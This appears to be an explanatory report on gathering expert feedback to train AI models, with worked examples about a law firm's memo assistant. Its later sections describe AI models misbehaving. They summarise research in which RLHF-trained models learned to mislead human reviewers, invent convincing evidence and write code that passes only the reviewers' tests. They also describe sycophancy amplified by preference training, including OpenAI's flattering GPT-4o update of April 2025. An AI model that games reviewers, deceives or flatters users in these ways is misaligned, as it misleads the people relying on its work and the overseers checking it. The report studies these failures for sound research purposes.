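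Reweighting also can't supply information that the old labels lack. If only three of the firm's labelled pairs resemble the current model's memos, the reward model will depend heavily on those three judgements. The researchers present reweighting as a cheaper alternative to new labels, but their main comparison didn't include a model trained on fresh judgements from the same simulated labeller. The method looks most useful between rounds, before the lawyers have read the new drafts.

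### What to carry from one round to the next

A developer who collects new labels has to decide what to do with the old labels, the old reward models and the current language model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared the options over four rounds, using a language model with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each round, a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human labellers and compared answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. They repeated most experiments eight times.

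| Decision | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels train the reward model | All rounds; the latest only; a fixed number drawn from all rounds | Using all rounds was clearly best, and the other two were similar |
| Which reward model scores the answers | The latest; several ways of combining it with earlier ones | Little difference for small reward models; some combinations did much better with larger ones |
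| Where the language model restarts | The model from before reinforcement learning; the latest version; a blend | Restarting from before reinforcement learning was the most reliable |

The first result may be due more to the number of labels than to their age. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on labels from every round had four times as many as the others. With the same total number of labels, a mixture from all four rounds did only slightly better than labels from the latest round alone. Since a developer has already paid for the old labels, it should usually keep them.

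People's criteria can drift between rounds. This experiment couldn't detect that exception because its simulated labeller applies the same standard in every round. The firm should therefore check Ames's regraded memos for drift before it combines the rounds.

The choice of starting point mattered because damage from one round could carry over to the next. Models that continued from the latest version over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite new labels. Blending the latest version with its own starting point led to steady improvement on average, but some badly over-optimised runs didn't recover. Restarting avoids this problem but discards whatever useful training the language model has had. Meta restarted from the base model for each new version of Llama 2.

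Ackermann and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their models kept improving when they continued from the latest version. One likely reason for the difference is that Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty for straying, 0.0001 compared with Ackermann and colleagues' 0.05, although the scores were on different scales, so the penalties aren't directly comparable. Continuing may be safe if no round goes badly wrong, but the firm has few ways to detect damage early, so restarting looks like the better choice.

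All the repeated methods did better than a single round. After heavy training, the single-round model's true score fell below zero, while the scores of models that restarted in each round stayed positive. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. But three rounds may not be enough elsewhere. The language model was tiny by current standards and may have had little room to improve, and Meta's fourteenth version still brought one of its largest increases in engagement.

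### Whether the rounds or the final dataset carry the benefit

If a developer restarts the language model in every round, the final version has had only one round of reinforcement learning. It can benefit from earlier rounds only through the labels and the reward model. This suggests that repeated rounds help mainly by producing a better dataset, and that the same dataset might work just as well in a single pass.

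*ABot-ER* (2026) compares training in repeated rounds with training once, using a model that answers questions about what a robot sees and plans what it should do. In each round, the developers diagnosed the current model's errors, revised the training data to address them and trained again. They then trained the same early version of the model once on the final dataset.

| | Single pass | Six rounds |
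|---|---|---|
| Average over all twelve tests | 60.00 | 60.09 |
| Nine question-answering tests | 64.44 | 63.98 |
| Planning a whole task in advance | 66.34 | 63.52 |
| Household tasks, step by step | 25.00 | 30.00 |
| Rearrangement tasks, step by step | 48.67 | 51.67 |

The single pass matched the six rounds on average with a fifth as much training. The model trained in six rounds did better on the two tests that require acting step by step and responding to what happens. Repeated correction might help most with tasks like these, but the differences are small. On the household test, the two models succeeded on 75 and 90 of the 300 tasks, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

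Developers still need the rounds to produce the final dataset, but the result suggests that they can reuse it to train another model instead of repeating the whole process. The *ABot-ER* team did this with four more models, from 2 to 35 billion parameters. All four learned the full range of skills, although the team didn't run six rounds on them for comparison.

This may apply less well to the firm's labels, because the robot data consists mostly of questions with correct answers, which stay correct whichever model is trained on them. A comparison between two weak memos is much less useful once the model no longer writes weak memos. If Ames also corrects some of the drafts, the corrected versions should stay useful for longer.

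*ABot-ER* also didn't test expert reviews. Experts helped set the rules for data quality in the first rounds, and the later rounds ran automatically under those rules. The firm could run a more relevant test at little extra cost. After the third round, it could take the model from before the first round, train it once on all 900 comparisons, and have the lawyers compare its memos blind with those of a model trained continuously through all three rounds. To find out whether fresh labels were worth the wait, it would also need a third model, trained on 900 comparisons of the first model's drafts. Collecting those comparisons would take as much of the lawyers' time as the original project.

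## Choosing which outputs experts review

The firm's lawyers read 200 drafts in a round, but the model can write thousands, so someone has to choose which drafts the lawyers see. A random draw, the obvious method, includes few examples of rare faults. If 1 draft in 100 cites an invented case, the lawyers will see about two such drafts a round, and the reward model will learn almost nothing about that fault.

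### Three ways to choose

Random selection gives every output the same chance of review. It often misses rare faults, but it is the simplest way to estimate how common faults are.

The alternative is active learning, in which the model's own predictions determine what people label next. It has two main forms.

Uncertainty-based selection sends reviewers the items the model is least sure about. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information that one comparison gives about the gap between two drafts' scores is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the lawyer prefers the first draft. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%, so a label on an even pair gives nearly three times as much information. But a pair may look even because the lawyers disagree about it, in which case one more label does little to resolve the uncertainty.

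With relevance-based selection, reviewers get the items most likely to have a particular property, such as a known fault.

### Finding documents for a lawsuit

Methods for choosing what experts review have been tested longest in litigation, where lawyers review documents. In a US lawsuit, one side can ask the other for every document on a subject, and the other must search for them within reason. That may mean finding a few thousand emails among a million. The usual measure of success is recall, the share of relevant documents that the search finds.

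Lawyers can badly overestimate how many of the relevant documents they have found. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Across 51 requests, they had found about 20% on average. About 80% of what they retrieved was relevant, which may be why the searches looked successful. Manual review is also unreliable. Grossman and Cormack reported in 2011 that manual reviewers found between 25% and 80% of relevant documents, while software-assisted reviews found between 67% and 86%.

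Much of the evidence on how to choose the documents comes from these two researchers, a computer scientist and a lawyer. They favour continuous active learning, a relevance-based method that Cormack helped to develop. Their 2015 version works like this:

1. The reviewer supplies one relevant document, which can be artificial, such as the text of the request itself.
2. The software picks 100 random documents and temporarily labels them "not relevant". If relevant documents are rare, few of these labels will be wrong.
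3. The software trains a classifier, a program that scores documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and then discards the 100 temporary labels.
4. The reviewer reads the highest-scoring unread document and labels it.
5. The software adds that label to the training data and returns to step 2. Each batch is a tenth larger than the last, rounded up, so the reviewer reads one document, then two, then three, and about 100 at a time after some 30 rounds.
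6. The review ends when the reviewer has found enough.

The classifier only has to pick the next batch for experts to review, so it doesn't need to sort the whole collection well. The software replaces the classifier once it has picked that batch.

*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared an earlier version of this method, which started from 1,000 documents found by keyword search, with two other methods. One trained its classifier on random documents, and the other on the documents its classifier scored as most uncertain. Both of these methods then stopped training, and reviewers read the documents the final classifier ranked highest. The tests used four requests from a research competition and four real legal matters. The collections held from 294,000 to 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25% to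 3.92% were relevant.

The table shows how many documents people had to read, including those used for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones.

| How the software chose training documents | Total, eight matters | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous active learning | 75,000 | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Uncertainty-based, ideal amount of training | 83,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| Uncertainty-based, 8,000 training documents | 133,000 | 10,000 | 53,000 |
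| Uncertainty-based, 2,000 training documents | 763,000 | 5,000 | 237,000 |
| Random, ideal amount of training | 365,000 | 7,000 | 99,000 |

With random selection, reviewers had to read nearly five times as much as with continuous active learning, even with the ideal amount of training. Uncertainty-based selection nearly matched continuous active learning, but only if training stopped at the right moment, which nobody can identify without already knowing the answers.

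Choosing the starting documents at random instead of by keyword search made little difference in most cases. But where only 0.25% of documents were relevant, a random starting set of 1,000 contained only two relevant ones, and reviewers using continuous active learning had to read 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. Some lawyers had argued that the starting set must be random, because a keyword search might bias everything that follows. In 2015, a federal judge accepted in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that the starting set matters much less with continuous active learning.

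In their 2015 paper, Cormack and Grossman tested the single-document version on 211 topics, using material that included news stories as well as legal documents. On nearly all the topics, it matched or beat the results it was compared with, which came from the 2014 version for 111 topics and from earlier research teams for the other 100. On a few topics, it found almost nothing beyond the starting document. Cormack and Grossman point out that a failure this obvious at least prompts the reviewer to start again with a different document.

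Having people help select outputs for expert review may not improve the selection. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, report that a fully automatic method scored 0.71 in a 2016 competition, while two efforts in which people helped with the selection scored 0.67 and 0.51. Two efforts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

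These results apply only partly to training a model, because lawyers in a lawsuit want every relevant document, whereas the firm wants labels that improve its assistant. Relevance-based selection would be useful for finding more cases of a known fault. For example, Ames could supply one memo with an invented citation, and the software would search for others. But if most of the reward model's training data came from such searches, invented citations would be far more common in that data than in the assistant's usual output, and the reward model might learn little about anything else.

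### What lawyers' mistakes do

Whenever the software needed a label in these experiments, it received the one that a reviewer had given in an earlier review, mistakes included, so no lawyers read documents during the experiments. In one of the real matters, only 31% of the documents that the first reviewer had marked relevant were judged relevant in the final review. Continuous active learning still reached 75% recall after 11,000 documents. Cormack and Grossman conclude that one fallible reviewer is enough, and that a senior partner doesn't need to label the training documents.

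That seems right for scattered mistakes and for reviewers who mark too much as relevant. It is less reassuring for a reviewer who always overlooks one kind of document, because those labels would steer the software away from that kind. The simulated reviewer also gave a document the same label every time it appeared, while fatigue or the preceding documents may influence a real reviewer's labels.

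### Knowing when to stop

Under US procedural rules, a search can end when the burden of continuing outweighs the likely benefit. That is a legal judgement, but to make it, lawyers need to know the search's recall, which is the share of relevant documents it has found.

A random sample can provide an estimate of recall, but it may have to be large. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) calculate in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that estimating recall to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires a sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, someone has to read about 38,500 to find that many. With continuous active learning, each of the eight reviews above took less than half that much reading.

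Many reviewers therefore use rules of thumb. In 450 simulated reviews of news articles with a recall target of 70%, one popular rule was to stop as soon as a batch of 200 contained 20 or fewer relevant documents. It typically missed the target by about 50 percentage points and required 13.7 times the minimum review effort, including the effort of finishing the review after stopping too soon. A better rule, which stops when relevant documents turn up much less often than before, typically missed by 18 points and required 2.4 times the minimum effort.

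Even a random sample gives a misleading estimate if reviewers keep checking it and stop at the first good result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows this with a large collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is 50% recall, meaning that reviewers find half of the relevant documents. They draw a sample of 10 documents in advance and stop when the main review has reached 5 of them. On average, they stop at about 45% recall, because they are more likely to stop when luck has made the estimate too high. A developer makes a similar mistake by testing one version after another on the same questions and releasing the first that passes.

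Lewis and colleagues correct for this by requiring reviewers to find a larger share of the sample's relevant documents than the target recall. Suppose the goal is 80% recall with 95% confidence, and the sample contains 14 relevant documents. The reviewers must continue until they have found all 14. If they had found only 80% of the relevant documents overall, the chance that all 14 were among them would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, which is just under the 5% allowed.

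With 30 relevant documents in the sample, reviewers can stop after finding 28 of them. The larger sample costs more to collect but often saves money, because the last few documents can be very hard to find. For one category of news articles, the worst of 100 simulated reviews cost 14 times as much with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30.

A labelling mistake matters much more in the samples used to measure progress than in the training data. If a reviewer wrongly marks one irrelevant document in a sample as relevant, and the stopping rule requires finding every document marked relevant in that sample, the review could continue through most of the collection before reaching it. The firm should therefore label these samples most carefully.

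Grossman wrote in *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools* in January 2021 that no recognised body had set a standard for an acceptable result in these reviews.

### What language models have changed

The software in those experiments had no information about a request until reviewers started labelling. Since 2025, lawyers have increasingly been able to skip that stage by describing in writing what counts as relevant and having a language model judge every document against the description.

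A medical study gives some evidence of how well this works. Researchers reviewing the evidence on a medical question have a task much like the lawyers', since they must find every eligible study among thousands. In *CARF* (Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues, 2026), three experts screened 5,263 records for a review of how researchers establish causes of death. Of the 1,000 articles in the test set, 166 were eligible.

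Three large language models, given written instructions but no training on the task, each found 153 to 156 of the eligible articles and wrongly included 117 to 149 others. A smaller model trained on 3,858 expert decisions found 151 and wrongly included 106. With thousands of labels, the small model therefore performed about as well as the large ones did with a good description of the task.

This lets experts spend less time teaching the software what the request means and more time writing the description and checking the results. It doesn't solve the stopping problem, though, because the lawyers still need to know how many relevant documents the model rejected, and they can't learn that by reading only the documents it accepted.

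### How much feedback was enough

Agarwal and colleagues also asked whether experts' explanations add anything beyond their decisions. A language model screened the training articles without seeing the experts' decisions and wrote out its reasoning. It disagreed with the experts on 1,346 of 3,833 articles, and for each one an expert wrote a note explaining what was wrong with the reasoning. The researchers then trained the smaller model on the reasoning, the notes and the decisions.

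| Expert notes used in training | Eligible articles found (of 166) | Articles wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153 | 108 |
| 500 | 160 | 137 |
| 1,346 | 160 | 119 |

The model seems to have gained most of the benefit with 500 notes. With 100, it did about as well as the version trained on decisions alone. But the researchers trained each version only once, and the improvement amounts to seven articles, so luck could account for much of it. All three versions also learned from every expert decision, so the result suggests how many notes were enough but gives little evidence about how many decisions the model needed.

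*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find the sentences in a report that point to an overdose, such as a mention of a syringe at the scene. Three larger models supplied the first labels, and experts then corrected the trained model's output. They made 111 edits to remove sentences that didn't support the finding, 70 to add missed evidence and 23 to fix where a passage began or ended.

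These corrections raised the model's F1 from 0.602 to 0.684. F1 combines the share of extracted sentences that are correct with the share of correct sentences that the model extracted, and a perfect score is 1. F1 for a history of using methamphetamine or other stimulants rose from 0.30 to 0.62, but F1 for injection equipment fell from 0.82 to 0.79.

The F1 score for the drug PCP stayed at zero after the corrections. Gupta and colleagues suspect that PCP was too rare in the data, but ketamine was even rarer and scored a perfect 1.0 both before and after the corrections. The test data had only two or three cases of each drug, so neither score is very reliable.

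A system can use expert corrections without changing its model. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about 159 records of cancer trials. Some questions ask for facts the table implies but doesn't list, such as whether a treatment includes a platinum drug. The researchers simulated expert corrections on 299 questions by supplying the right answers. The system turned these corrections into 24 short programs and stored 72 approved database queries for reuse.

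On 1,201 new questions, F1 rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. The system also improved on trials that the corrections had never covered, so it wasn't just memorising answers. Most of the gain came from a few kinds of question. F1 for dosing schedules rose from 21% to 93%, while 20 of the 31 kinds changed by less than one percentage point.

The system applied one stored rule to questions about a neighbouring group of drugs, which cut F1 on those 17 questions from 100% to 5.9%. An expert could find and delete such a rule, which is much harder to do with a mistake that is part of a model's weights. No clinician used the system, so the experiment doesn't show whether busy experts would write such clean corrections or notice the bad rule.

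A few hundred corrections helped in each of these studies, but the tasks were narrow. The number of kinds of mistake a model makes probably matters more than the number of corrections. With 300 well-chosen corrections, the firm could cover each kind 30 times if its assistant makes ten kinds of mistake, but most kinds would get no correction if it makes a thousand.

### Corrections that point in one direction

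Reviewing only the model's mistakes can also teach it a bias. In the evidence-screening study, most of the experts' notes overturned a decision to include an article. The trained model learned to reconsider its initial decisions, but mainly to exclude articles.

Self-correction usually helped. Among 834 ineligible articles, the model corrected itself on 271 and wrongly included only 3 of them, compared with 116 of the other 563. Among the 166 eligible articles, it wrongly excluded 6, including 4 of the 11 on which it corrected itself. Self-correction may not have caused all of this, since the model may have reconsidered the articles that looked doubtful, but the pattern matches the notes. Wrongly excluding an eligible article is the more serious mistake, because nobody looks again at excluded articles, while a later reader can remove an ineligible one.

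Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding notes that confirm correct inclusions. Ames should likewise mark some memos whose firm conclusions were justified. If Ames comments only on memos that sound too confident, the assistant may learn to hedge everything.

### The selection trap

Another problem with studying disagreements is that the expert is sometimes wrong. Suppose an expert and a model each judge 1,000 items. The expert is wrong on 5% and the model on 10%, and their mistakes are independent.

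| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 855 | 95 |
| Expert wrong | 45 | 5 |

On 140 items, either the expert or the model is right, but not both. The expert is wrong on 45 of these, or 32%. If a developer trains only on apparent model failures, about 32% of the labels will be wrong, compared with 5% in the full set.

This problem gets worse as the model improves. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, the expert is wrong and the model right on 49 items, while the reverse is true of only 19. Expert mistakes then account for 72% of these 68 items. A selection method that worked well in round one could therefore do harm by round three, even if the experts are as careful as before.

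In the evidence-screening study, a real but milder example, an expert reviewed the 1,346 disagreements again and changed 114 (8.5%) of the original decisions. If mistakes were independent, that would fit an expert error rate of about 4% and a model error rate of about a third. The experts were about as accurate as in the invented example, but the model was much weaker, so most disagreements were model errors.

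Humanity's Last Exam is a more worrying case. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released this set of 2,500 very hard questions in 2025. Specialists submitted questions with answers, and human reviewers saw a question only if leading models failed it. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, out of more than 70,000 attempts (Phan et al., 2025).

If 5% of the submitted answers were wrong, nearly all of those questions would pass the filter, because it would mark a model wrong for giving the true answer. About 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%, would then have wrong answers. This is only a rough estimate, since many attempts were probably reworked versions of the same question, and reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000.

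Later audits found error rates of roughly that size. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined had answers that conflicted with published research. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but scientists have made only a handful of atoms of it, and it may not be a gas. The exam's makers did their own check and put the figure for these fields at about 18%.

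*HLE-Verified* (2026), an outside revision of the whole of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), approved 641 questions unchanged, corrected 1,170 and left 689 marked as uncertain. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

The filter may not have caused all of these errors. Specialists would make more mistakes than usual when writing extremely hard questions, and only an audit of the questions that the models answered correctly could separate the two causes. Still, the filter would have kept nearly every question to which the specialist had given a wrong answer, so the human review that followed needed to be unusually strict.

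By the same arithmetic, disagreements are a good place to look for expert mistakes. In the invented example, a second expert who rechecked the 140 disputed items would see 45 of the first expert's 50 errors. At half an hour an item, this would take 70 hours, compared with 500 to recheck everything. Agarwal and colleagues tried this on 14 known labelling errors, and the model's disagreements included 11 of them.

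The second expert should judge each item without knowing which answer came from the model, and the developers should hold back any disputed label until that check is done. The firm should also recheck a random sample of the items on which the lawyer and the model agreed, because reviewing only disagreements could miss the 5 that both got wrong.

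## Faults that reviewers do not catch

The items that the expert and the model both get wrong are the hardest to find. Suppose the assistant's memo on the delivery driver relies on a real case and quotes it correctly, but a higher court reversed that case last month. Ames, Boyd and Cole all miss the reversal and approve the memo. Because all three agree, the firm has no reason to look again, and the memo would also count as a success in a blind test by the same lawyers.

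### How missed faults spread

The worry about such faults rests on a short argument:

1. Reviewers miss some faults.
2. Training rewards whatever passes review.
3. So the faults that reviewers miss become more common.

The first premise is true, but the argument requires something stronger, that reviewers consistently miss some kinds of fault. If Ames overlooks one fault in ten through tiredness, regardless of kind, sound memos are still usually preferred to faulty ones, and training still favours them. The second premise holds only if the lawyers' labels are the only check. If a program also looks up the later history of every cited case, the memo loses points for citing the reversed case whether or not a lawyer notices it. The model must also produce the missed fault at least occasionally, or training cannot reward it.

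Even then, the model may improve overall. Say 60 of 100 early memos are sound, 30 have faults the lawyers notice and 10 have faults they always miss. If training eliminates the 30 and leaves the other two kinds in the same proportion, about 86% of the new memos are sound and 14% have faults the lawyers miss. The memos are much better overall, but the lawyers no longer catch any of the faulty ones, down from three quarters before.

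For quality to fall as well, reviewers must prefer answers with the hidden fault to sound ones. That can happen when the law is unsettled, because a confidently wrong memo may read better than a sound one that admits the doubt. This problem is harder to notice than over-optimisation against a reward model, which a lawyer might notice by reading the padded memos.

### Testing the argument on people

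*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters, far weaker than today's, and had people judge the models' answers before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could count the reviewers' mistakes.

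| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

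Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Guessing between two options gives an error rate of 50%, so the reviewers in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

The reviewers' comments suggest how this happened. The untrained reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which alerted reviewers. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

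The programming result follows partly from the study's design. In a pilot, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. Training on that reward was almost certain to produce programs that pass simple tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and ran it again, they found no evidence for the original claims. Their criticism does not refute the general argument, but it means the numbers in the table can't be relied on to predict what ordinary training does. Still, regardless of how the wrong answers were produced, reviewers with three minutes accepted about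 two thirds of the polished ones.

Other work gives mixed evidence on whether training makes faults harder to catch. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that feedback training raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, the same training increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper tracked, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that a model's fabrications became easier to identify as training to persuade went on, possibly because nothing in that training penalized obvious ones. Training rewards hiding a fault only if the reviewer would otherwise find it, so moderately careful review might produce subtler faults than careless review does. No experiment here tests that directly.

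### Correcting the examples instead of the model

Even when reviewers are unreliable, developers can choose how to use their judgements. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) compared two uses of the same kind of feedback in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. In most of their experiments, a small model stood in for the unreliable human. It wrote the example answers that a larger model learned to imitate, and then chose between pairs of answers. The tasks were maths problems, database queries and safe instruction-following.

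The larger model learned to imitate the small model's examples and outperformed it, but fell well short of what it achieved with correct examples. The next step, direct preference optimisation, improved the model when the comparisons were perfect. When the comparisons came from the small model, this step added little or nothing and sometimes made the larger model worse.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to β, the setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. A loose setting let the model over-optimise on mistaken comparisons, while a tight one kept it close to a starting model that had already copied the mistakes in its examples. No setting both protected the model from the mistaken comparisons and let it unlearn the bad examples.

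Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the examples:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the other half. (A model tends to repeat the mistakes in answers it has learned from.)
3. Ask the reviewer to compare each new answer with the old one.
4. Replace the old answer if the reviewer prefers the new one, but replace no more than 15% of the answers in a round, starting with the most confident choices.
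5. Train a fresh model on the revised examples, and repeat.

This method beat preference training in all four combinations of task and models. Replacing answers without the comparisons made the model worse.

Mediocre reviewers can be good enough. Suppose the firm's model rewrites its 500 example memos, and in 100 cases exactly one of the two versions is sound: the new one in 60 cases and the old one in 40. A lawyer who picks the sound version 60% of the time introduces 36 improvements and 16 new faults, a net gain of 20. Each mistaken choice spoils one example, whereas in preference training the same mistake can contribute to a general tendency that the model then takes much further.

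The researchers also tried it with human workers, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped wood. Another worker chose to replace that answer with the model's, which correctly described a machine-learning method. Over two rounds, refinement again did better than preference training when GPT-4o judged the final answers.

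The participants were poor writers but decent judges. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resembled their simulations with bad examples and reliable comparisons. The study tested only direct preference optimisation, not training with a separate reward model. Refinement does not fix a fault that reviewers consistently prefer. If lawyers always chose the confident wrong memo over the hesitant right one, each round would add more wrong memos to the examples.

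### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, which means affirming what the user says or implies even when it is wrong, may be the easiest of these faults for a model to produce. For example, a client writes that the driver is obviously a contractor, and the assistant finds reasons to agree. A reviewer who holds the same belief will see that agreement as a strength of the answer.

There is evidence that preference labels reward agreement, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer responses that match their beliefs. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found more social sycophancy in the preferred answers of four datasets, though the differences were small. The paper's own analysis of three large preference datasets separates cases where the user deserved agreement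 from cases where they didn't. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

A small bias can still have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two replies 52% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives it a score 0.08 higher. If training maximises the score minus λ times the distance from the reference model, the ideal result multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by:

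e^(score gap / λ) = e^(0.08 / 0.05) ≈ 5

A model that started out writing the agreeable reply half the time would end up writing it 83% of the time. Real training seldom reaches this ideal, and other parts of the reward may favor the less agreeable reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states that, in general, sycophancy increases if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring replies.

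Reading the training data more carefully may not help reviewers catch a fault. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training on pairs of answers that came from different models. The more sycophantic the source of the preferred answers was relative to the source of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to become. No single pair contained an explicit case of sycophancy, so an expert checking pairs one at a time would have found nothing to correct. For example, if the source of the preferred answers gives in to false claims 20% of the time and the source of the rejected ones 5% of the time, the preference data can pass on that difference even when the pairs are about unrelated matters. The researchers tried to filter out the responsible examples, but could reduce the effect only by discarding a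 large part of the data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic model and then explained how it had passed review. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The problem was clear to the company by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

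The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results for a version without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

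OpenAI had three sources of evidence about the model before the launch. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users had tried the model in a live comparison and seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new version, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions, although the company had discussed the risk for some time.

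OpenAI then had to decide whether an unexplained feeling was enough reason not to launch when the numbers were positive. It launched because of the signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The experts had noticed something real but hadn't turned it into a criterion, much as the mental-health clinicians in OpenAI's workshops had trouble writing down when it helps to play down a client's feelings. A vague objection is easy to overrule when the tests show progress. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this case doesn't show that developers should always defer to such doubts. It would have been better to delay the launch for a few days and ask the testers to find conversations that showed what bothered them, which could have become a test.

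OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when metrics are good.

### When the model outperforms the reviewer

The testers could at least sense the problem, but reviewers may have less to offer when a model is better at the task than they are.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a system called MAI-DxO in October 2026. The system uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask a patient, order tests, consider the results and update its hypotheses (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). According to 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), it was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with textbooks and internet search were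 right on 36%. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. In April, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported a separate study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency patients.

Suppose a developer hired the physicians from the Microsoft study to correct the system on the hardest cases, and trained it on the physician's diagnosis whenever the two differed. The selection trap would be severe. If the physicians' mistakes were independent of the system's, the physician alone would be right in about 6 cases out of 100 and the system alone in about 53, so the system would learn nearly nine mistakes for every improvement.

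This is a strong argument against using generalists' own diagnoses as labels, but a weaker one against having them review the system's diagnoses, because the physicians had to find the answer themselves. Someone who would never have thought of a rare disease may still recognise that it explains the symptoms once the system names it, and may notice that one test result doesn't fit. The published figures don't show how well the physicians would have done that. 박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the comparison group was made up of internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals send cases this difficult to specialists or teams. The 36% therefore doesn't measure what the best human reviewers could do.

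The cases also came with known diagnoses. When doctors eventually learn the right answer, often from a biopsy or an operation, developers can train on that instead of on anyone's opinion. Few legal memos get such a test, because most legal advice never reaches a court. Diagnosis is also only part of a physician's work. A physician who is worse than a model at naming rare diseases can still judge whether a risky test is worth ordering for a frail patient, or whether an explanation would frighten someone needlessly.

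### What helps reviewers catch more

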